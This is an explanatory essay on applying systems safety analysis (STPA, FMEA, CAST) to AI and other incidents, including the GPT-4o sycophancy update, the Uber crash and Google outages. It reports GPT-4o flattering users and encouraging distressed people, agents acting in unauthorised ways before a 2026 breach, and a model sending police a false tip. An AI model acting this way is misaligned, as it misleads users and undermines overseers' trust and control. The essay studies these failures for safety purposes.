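| Designing launch tests | Decide what a model has to pass | The tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users | OpenAI expected this update to be fairly subtle |
| Testing by hand | Notice what automated tests miss | Nobody had explicitly told the testers to look for sycophancy | Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style |
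| Approving the launch | Weigh all the evidence | Good test results, users who liked the model, and some uneasy testers | Measurements seemed more reliable than a feeling |

OpenAI approved the new model mainly because its test results looked good. Offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of test questions, were generally positive. So was the A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and measured their reactions.

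But the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training, and OpenAI's A/B tests also count those ratings. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a model trained to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval. The good A/B result was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI has acknowledged that the A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy, though it did not explicitly connect this to the use of the same ratings in training.

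An average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose that users approve of 80 per cent of the old model's answers. The new model raises this to 84 per cent in 99 conversations out of 100, but in the remaining one it encourages somebody in distress. Overall approval would rise to about 83 per cent even if all the distressed users disapproved, and some of them might have approved.

### Requirement, warning or training effect

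The GPT-4o update involved an incomplete requirement. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but no launch test measured it and there was no set limit on how much was acceptable. OpenAI was also researching related behaviour, such as a model mirroring its user, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. It is unclear from the accounts why. It would be a failure of communication if the researchers never told the people who designed the launch tests about the work, but not if everyone knew about it and considered it unfinished.

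Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered withholding the update for that reason, but discounted the warning and launched the update. The warning had reached decision-makers in time for them to act on it, but the testers had not named a hazard, and the process did not specify what should happen when testers and measurements disagreed.

Whether it was reasonable to discount the warning depends partly on how often testers gave similar warnings about models that turned out to be fine. Suppose that 1 update in 20 has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers are uneasy about 80 per cent of those. If they are also uneasy about 40 per cent of sound updates, an update that makes them uneasy has about a 10 per cent chance of having a serious fault. If they are uneasy about only 5 per cent of sound updates, the chance is 46 per cent. OpenAI has not published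 the figures needed for this calculation. But even a 10 per cent chance would justify a few days of extra testing for a product with 500 million users, because the testers' unease could be turned into specific questions to test.

The sycophancy itself came from training. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new reward based on users' ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately before combining them. It then evaluated the combined model, but not for sycophancy.

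The training effect explains why the model flattered people, and the other two problems explain why OpenAI released it. A launch test for sycophancy might have caught the fault. Without the fault, the lack of a test would have done no harm this time, but later updates would still have been unprotected.

Deadline pressure may have contributed, but neither account mentions it. The original GPT-4o reportedly had one week of testing in 2024, but that is not evidence about this update. An investigator would need to know when the testers raised their concerns, who heard them, and whether a launch date had already been set.

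OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a proxy measurement or testers' impressions. It also planned to let some users opt in to testing before certain launches. These volunteers could give more detailed feedback than a thumbs-up, but they may not resemble people who turn to ChatGPT in distress.

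These changes address both the incomplete requirement and the discounted warning. But the published commitments don't specify who can order a hold or how much unease justifies one. A more precise rule might be that if two testers independently report the same unease, a named person must hold the launch until somebody has tested a specific explanation for it. *Engineering a Safer World* advises giving every recommendation a deadline and a responsible person, then checking whether it worked. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 suggests that a model's behaviour can now stop a launch there, though it doesn't show that the 2025 changes were the reason.

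### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and a human operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

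The driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movements at each switch. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

Other people at Uber knew about jaywalkers. The company trained its operators to watch for them, partly by using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB did not establish whether the operators' knowledge reached the software designers. The designers may have known about the gap in the software and relied on operators to compensate for it, in which case the training was part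 of the plan. To find out, an investigator would need the software requirements and any reports about jaywalkers that operators had sent back.

Several of Uber's decisions made safety depend more heavily on the operator:

| Decision | Reason | What the operator then had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Make no provision for jaywalkers | The NTSB gives none | Notice anyone crossing and predict where they would go |
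| Delay emergency braking for one second, and never brake hard just to soften an unavoidable crash | False alarms could cause dangerous manoeuvres | Recognise the emergency and brake, with no alert when the delay began |
| Disable Volvo's automatic braking while Uber's system was driving | The radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not choose between two sets of commands | Act as the backup |
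| Use one operator instead of two | A tablet had made it easier to record events, and Uber could run more cars | Watch the road and record events alone |

Each decision whose reason was recorded is understandable, but together they left an inattentive operator as almost the only protection against a crash. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of Leveson's book, observes that designs often become unsafe when later changes violate the assumptions of the original hazard analysis. At Uber, no one seems to have been responsible for considering the changes together. The test division had no formal safety plan, safety department or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also handled safety, but had no experience in safety management.

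The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. They also noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails.

Uber had evidence that operators were not always paying attention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 who had broken its ban on phones, retraining nine and dismissing nine. There may have been more, because managers usually checked the videos from inside the cars only after somebody had reported a possible violation. Uber treated these cases as individual misconduct, but they were also feedback that the safety of the whole test programme depended on a doubtful assumption that operators would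 stay attentive.

Uber's earlier record may have made the risk seem small. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. To avoid hindsight bias, an analyst should include such reassuring evidence along with the warnings.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system while distracted by a phone. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing as contributing factors. A CAST analysis would use the same facts without singling out one cause. The choice of analysis affects what people do next, since dismissing the operator would have left the other safeguards missing.

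After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's braking system could stay on. In simulations that assumed perfect sensors, Volvo found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, and reduced the impact speed to below 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. Uber also changed its software to account for jaywalkers, put a second operator back in the cars and created a separate safety department.

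### When the explanation is technical

Two events in 2026 raise similar questions about warnings. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI team had seen agents behaving in unauthorised ways about a month before a monitoring alert on 27 June, and that the on-call staff who handled the alert decided not to stop the evaluation. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a false tip from an Anthropic model took two months to be detected and reported, a delay that police in Philadelphia had called "unacceptable".

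An engineer might object that communication is not the real problem in any of these cases. GPT-4o became sycophantic because of how OpenAI trained it, Uber's software could not recognise a woman pushing a bicycle, and a breach of another company's systems is a security failure. Better engineering could have prevented all of them, whatever the teams had told one another. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) similarly uses the GPT-4o update as an example of a "system factor", a problem in how developers build or train a system.

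The engineer is right that each event had a technical side, and an investigation that ignored it would leave the product faulty. But a technical explanation may not show why a known fault remained unrepaired. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant began with a component failure, a relief valve that stuck open. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, eleven such valves had stuck open at other plants in the previous nine years, and a similar sequence of events had occurred at another plant a year earlier. Three Mile Island's engineering firm had no formal procedure for reviewing reports from the plants it had built. Either a better valve or a working system for learning from those reports might have prevented the accident.

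After almost any incident, an investigator can find a message that looks like a warning, so finding one is weak evidence that miscommunication caused the incident. Leveson (2004) points out that the accident model an investigator uses influences which data they collect and which causes they find. An investigator who collects only emails, for example, will tend to find miscommunication and miss technical faults that system logs would show. Investigators therefore need evidence that could count against their preferred explanation.

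| Evidence | Result that suggests a communication failure | Result that suggests a technical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dated messages and testers' notes | Someone knew about the hazard, but the people who could act on it did not | Nobody could have known about it with the methods then available |
| Tests that existed at the time, rerun on the faulty version | They reveal the fault, and their owners had never told the launch team about them | They miss the fault |
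| Incidents after engineers repair the fault | Different faults get through because warnings still do not reach the right people | The same fault returns although everyone knows about it |

An incident can have both a technical cause and a communication failure behind it, so evidence of the first doesn't rule out the second. For example, retraining GPT-4o without the new reward could show whether that reward caused the sycophancy, but not how OpenAI decided to launch the model.

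A third possibility is that the right people knew about the hazard and went ahead anyway. This would be a failure of judgement or priorities, and more information might not have helped. The published evidence on GPT-4o partly supports this explanation, because the testers' unease did reach the people deciding on the launch. It is unclear whether any of them connected that unease with the earlier discussions of sycophancy, and therefore whether OpenAI accepted a risk it had recognised or failed to put the two pieces of information together.

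In the Uber case, an investigator would still need to find out whether the software designers knew how often people crossed the road outside crosswalks. In the Hugging Face breach, the investigator would need to find out whether the on-call staff knew what the other team had seen a month earlier. In the Philadelphia case, the investigator would need both the date Anthropic detected the tip and the date it told the police, because slow detection and slow reporting need different remedies.

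Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used. These records would help establish what a model did and why. To establish who knew what, a developer also has to keep testers' notes, the reasons for approving the launch and the messages in which people raised concerns. *Engineering a Safer World* describes an air traffic control project that made this easy by asking staff only to copy the safety engineers into their ordinary emails about problems. A developer should start keeping these records before launch, because people asked months later what they knew may unintentionally include what they have learned since.

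## Judging how far such an analysis can be trusted

An incident can expose a hazard that an earlier analysis missed, but a manager deciding whether to rely on an analysis can't wait for an incident. The manager has to go by how the analyst did the work and how the method has performed elsewhere. Several organisations have used STPA to find problems they had not known about, but it is much less clear whether this has made anyone safer.

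### Checking how the analyst did the work

| Check | What to ask for | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A grid of every control action against the four ways it can be unsafe | Empty cells, or "not applicable" without a reason |
| Traceability | The loss behind each finding, and the person responsible for the resulting constraint | A loss with no findings, or a constraint that belongs to "the team" |
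| Second analyst | A map and list that another person made before seeing the first ones | The second person only commented on a draft |
| Contact with the work | The roles of the people interviewed, and what the analyst changed afterwards | The map matches the official process exactly |
| Revision | The model version and team arrangements covered, a review date, and events that trigger an earlier review | The analysis describes a model no longer in use |

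Readers need to see the grid even when the list of findings is long. In the text-to-image study, Rismani and colleagues examined 13 control actions, which makes 52 cells, and listed 47 unsafe control actions. One cell can hold several entries and another none, so the total doesn't show whether they considered every cell.

Comparing two analysts' independent lists gives a rough estimate of how many unsafe control actions both missed. Suppose the first analyst finds 20, the second finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. The second analyst has found 60 per cent of the first analyst's entries. If 18 is also 60 per cent of all the unsafe control actions, there are about 30 in total. The two lists together contain 26, so both analysts missed about four. The number missed is probably higher, because both analysts will tend to find the obvious problems, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

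The second analyst should have a different background from the first and a real chance of changing the result. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people assigned to play devil's advocate had little effect when their colleagues saw the dissent as a formality. It also cites Jatho and colleagues, who found a sociologist particularly valuable as a critic.

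An analysis based only on documents can still be useful, but its findings about how teams coordinate are best treated as questions to ask those teams.

The analyst should also keep earlier versions of the analysis, so that a reader can see whether a finding disappeared because someone fixed the problem or changed an assumption. Kroll and colleagues describe how a stress test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

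Experiments can test some of the findings. In chaos engineering, engineers deliberately cause faults to see how a system responds. *The Intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026) describes a framework that turns each critical unsafe control action, such as a command that comes too late, into an experiment to run before deployment. Google's consulting arm has tried it on an AI messaging system. A developer could test its teams in a similar way by withholding the filtering requirements in a rehearsal and seeing whether filtering starts anyway.

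### Comparing STPA with failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method that starts from the steps of a process or the parts of a system. The analyst lists how each one could fail, then scores every failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, how likely it is to occur and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a number for ranking the failures. Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to the same image product:

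| Stage | Failure modes found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 22 | 22 |
| Model integration | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals are a coincidence, since an analyst can record the same problem as one entry or three. Both methods identified the filter that removes new English words, but only STPA produced entries about how one team passes requirements to another.

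One FMEA entry, on unfiltered sensitive data, gives the cause as "No requirement to filter data for sensitive data." An analyst who asked why there was no requirement might have reached the same finding as STPA. But FMEA uses the missing requirement to explain why a filter failed, and doesn't lead the analyst to ask who should have supplied it or when. In STPA, setting the requirement is itself a control action, so the analyst has to consider whether it could be late or wrong as well as missing.

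Rismani and colleagues found FMEA especially thorough for examining a process step by step. They suggest that the people who process the data could do FMEA themselves, while STPA needs someone with a view across teams. They would start STPA earlier, because it is often harder to change how the parts of a system interact than to change one part.

This was not a controlled comparison. The same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could carry over to the other. Nobody knows the full list of hazards, so the study can't show what share each method found. Leveson and Thomas write in the *STPA Handbook* that STPA has proved much cheaper than traditional methods, but they helped to develop it, and in this small case the two methods took about the same time.

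### What Google reports

Google is a relevant case because it is a large software company that also develops AI, although its published accounts are mainly about keeping online services running. In a pilot that Google described in 2021, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that had contributed to outages. Google judged that doing the analysis beforehand would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but it made that judgement with hindsight, when the relevant defects are easier to recognise.

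Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, report that an analysis now takes some weeks of engineers' time, and that Google has found hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage. They illustrate the method with an outage from 2021. A program at Google automatically reduces the computing resources reserved for services that don't use them. It received wrong figures for a critical service and calculated an allowance far below what the service needed. The program held the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody received a warning about it. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

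Engineers had paid a lot of attention to the program's calculation but less to the figures it used. The waiting period also gave no protection, because nobody had the information needed to use it. The waiting periods proposed for new AI models could fail in the same way.

Hundreds of scenarios are good evidence that STPA finds problems in complicated software. They don't show how many outages Google avoided, because some of the scenarios might never have happened. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that failures at Google have become rarer over 25 years, but Google used many other reliability methods in that time and began STPA training only in 2021.

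### A language-processing system at the Aerospace Corporation

The Aerospace Corporation, which advises on American space programmes, built a system to spot problems affecting several of its customers. Managers write a report at the end of each week. One language model picks out paragraphs with a negative tone, and another looks for similar problems across customers. If two problems are at least 65 per cent similar, a person reviews them.

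*Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) analysed this system and identified eight hazards. One was that managers might leave bad news out of their reports, in which case both models could work perfectly and still miss the problem. The proposed constraint was guidance from the chief engineer's office that emphasised reporting negative items. The office would also receive figures on how many negative items came in and from whom.

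The analysts proposed more than 100 mitigations. Some were technical, such as choosing suitable training data and monitoring what goes into the models. Others concerned how the company develops AI, including peer review, a standard design review and independent reviewers appointed by the project's sponsor. An analysis of the models alone would probably have produced few of these. Crombie and Byrne present the mitigations as proposals and give no results showing whether they worked.

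The arithmetic is also worth checking. The presentation gives 69 loss scenarios caused by unsafe control actions, but the categories listed under that total add up to 83, possibly because some scenarios belong to two categories. One category contains 39 scenarios because the analysts considered the same three causes for each of the 13 control loops. This was thorough, but it means the count partly reflects the template they used.

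Crombie and Byrne also began analysing a system that finds faint objects in infrared images. They treated it as an early concept and concentrated more on technical faults than on development processes, so their analysis isn't evidence that this second project had fewer organisational problems.

### Weaknesses of the method

Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts working from the same documents would choose different controllers and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which are meant to make an analyst's judgements open to inspection. That defence is reasonable if the analyst has written the judgements down, but not if the analysis leaves out the lawyers without giving a reason.

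Maps also capture informal influence poorly. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold. According to Kroll and colleagues, pressure at both NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from controlling the decision. A map could show that the engineers had a channel for their warnings, but not why the warnings had so little influence. An analyst at an AI developer can ask engineers which people's objections would make them stop work, then compare the answers with the arrows on the map.

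STPA doesn't estimate how likely anything is, which is a problem for a team with 47 findings and time to deal with five. Carlucci and colleagues left their findings unranked because the necessary data aren't public and invented figures would look more precise than they were. FMEA ranks failures by multiplying scores for severity, occurrence and detection, but the ranking can be misleading. A failure scored 9, 2 and 3 gets 54, and so does one scored 3, 6 and 3, though the first might be a rare leak of children's photographs and the second a frequent annoyance.

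It makes more sense to start with the findings whose harm would be most serious and hardest to reverse, then use the company's own records to estimate how often each unsafe control action occurs. If filtering requirements arrived late for 9 of the last 30 products, the company knows roughly how often this happens, though not how often it leads to harm.

The work also takes time and skill. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, describes a two-day course that was too short to teach people to draw useful maps. A later three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of the registrants came, and most attendees didn't go on to analyse their own systems. Rismani and colleagues add that a culture of fast launches could reduce the time analysts spend and the quality of their work. The companies where deadlines cause the most trouble may therefore produce the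 weakest analyses.

Google has responded by making the method more practical. In Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, two of its engineers discuss adapting STPA for commercial software. A small analysis can also be worthwhile. Holthaus shows a map with only four boxes, where the analysts immediately noticed that one controller lacked information it needed for its decisions. A hurried team could start with a single handover, such as the filtering requirements, and expand the analysis if it finds something.

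### Mistaking a finished analysis for a safe product

Kroll and colleagues, including Andrew Smart, who also worked on the text-to-image study, want researchers to apply Leveson's methods to AI. But they warn that the more detailed an analysis is, the greater the risk that people will take passing it as proof of safety. An analysis is valid only within the boundary the analyst has drawn. Suppose an analysis of the school product covers every way the filters could let a violent picture through, but leaves out a feature that lets pupils send pictures to one another. Two hundred careful pages on filters would reassure an executive, but the analysis would miss the risk of pupils using that feature to bully one another.

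Kroll and colleagues point out that an incident proves something was wrong, but a period without incidents after launch doesn't rule out a problem.

Another objection is that analyses lead to extra controls, which complicate a system and can cause new accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow is the best-known source of this concern. Leveson replies, and Kroll and colleagues agree, that added controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it. Controls added without such a model tend to stop matching the real system. Removing the hazard is better still. For example, a second violence filter would give the school product another threshold to maintain, while removing realistic pictures would make the product safer and simpler.

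This reply depends on the company keeping the model up to date. Kroll and colleagues are wary of safety documents that become rituals, and note that a large amount of irrelevant or incorrect paperwork can be worse than none. A reader can test for this by asking which decision the analysis changed. If nobody can name one, the company may have produced the document only to have it on file.

It also helps if executives agree in advance which findings will stop a launch. Software companies do this for reliability with an "error budget", a limit on how much a service may fail. When a service exceeds the limit, engineers can delay new features without arguing the case from the beginning. Executives can usually overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review.

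STPA has no pass mark; it produces constraints that somebody has to enforce, so saying "the product passed STPA" is misleading. A more accurate statement would include the boundary, date and assumptions of the analysis, and the constraints that nobody yet enforces.

### Using language models to suggest hazards

Much of the work in STPA is repetitive, so researchers have tried using language models for it. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to help analyse their hiking app. They listed 20 kinds of stakeholder and 145 losses, compared with six losses in the text-to-image study. The model helped them identify 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars. It then helped them merge similar hazards, reducing the list to 50, while people supervised how broadly to group them.

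The researchers said they would not have anticipated some of the hazards in the results, such as the app recommending trails in dangerous conditions. They then designed controls for three of the 50 hazards: poor personalisation, a lack of monitoring, and users' inability to withdraw consent. The dangerous trails were not among them. This was only a demonstration, so the choice may not reflect what the researchers would do for a real product. But it shows that people still have to decide which hazards matter, even when a model can list them easily.

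Hong and colleagues warn that the analysis can quickly become unmanageable, and that developers without safety training may rely too heavily on the model and do superficial work. They didn't measure which hazards the model missed.

Carlucci and colleagues used one language model to generate loss scenarios and a separate instance to group them into general types. They also used a model to read governance documents and check their findings against other sources, and reviewed that work by hand. They don't describe a similar check of the loss scenarios in their statement on the use of models. They acknowledge that using models this way can skew which scenarios an analyst considers, so they advise treating the results as candidates rather than a complete list.

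The skew could be worst for coordination hazards, because a model is likely to suggest problems that people have often written about, and companies rarely publish accounts of late or missing requirements. Grouping can also hide a rare but serious scenario inside a common type. Today's models are much more capable than GPT-4o and would probably suggest better candidates, but somebody would still have to supply facts about the team, such as that it never opens its requirements document.

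It therefore seems safer for people to interview the teams, draw the map and write their own list before asking a model to look for gaps. A person should check what the model merged or removed as well as what it added. Two runs of the same model shouldn't count as two analysts, because they are likely to miss the same things. Their lists would overlap heavily, which would make them look more complete than they were.

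### Whether incidents become rarer

None of the studies discussed here shows that an AI developer had fewer incidents after adopting STPA. Google's accounts come closest, but they only describe the scenarios it found and outages that an analysis might have prevented, and do not compare incident rates before and after adoption. Audits of how AI companies organise their safety work are uncommon, so outsiders have few chances to check.

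Such a comparison would be difficult even for a company with good records. Suppose a developer has 12 serious incidents in the year before it adopts STPA and 8 in the year after. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. The developer might also have adopted the method after an unusually bad year, in which case the number would probably have fallen anyway. The number could also rise because the analysis taught people to recognise and report problems they used to ignore.

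A developer could learn more by introducing STPA in some product teams before others and counting something more common than serious incidents, such as requirements that arrive after filtering has started. If requirements came late in 18 of 60 projects without the analysis and 6 of 60 with it, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The developer should choose the first teams at random, since volunteers may already communicate better. Even then, the result would show only that requirements arrived on time more often, and the developer would still have to find out whether the products did less harm.
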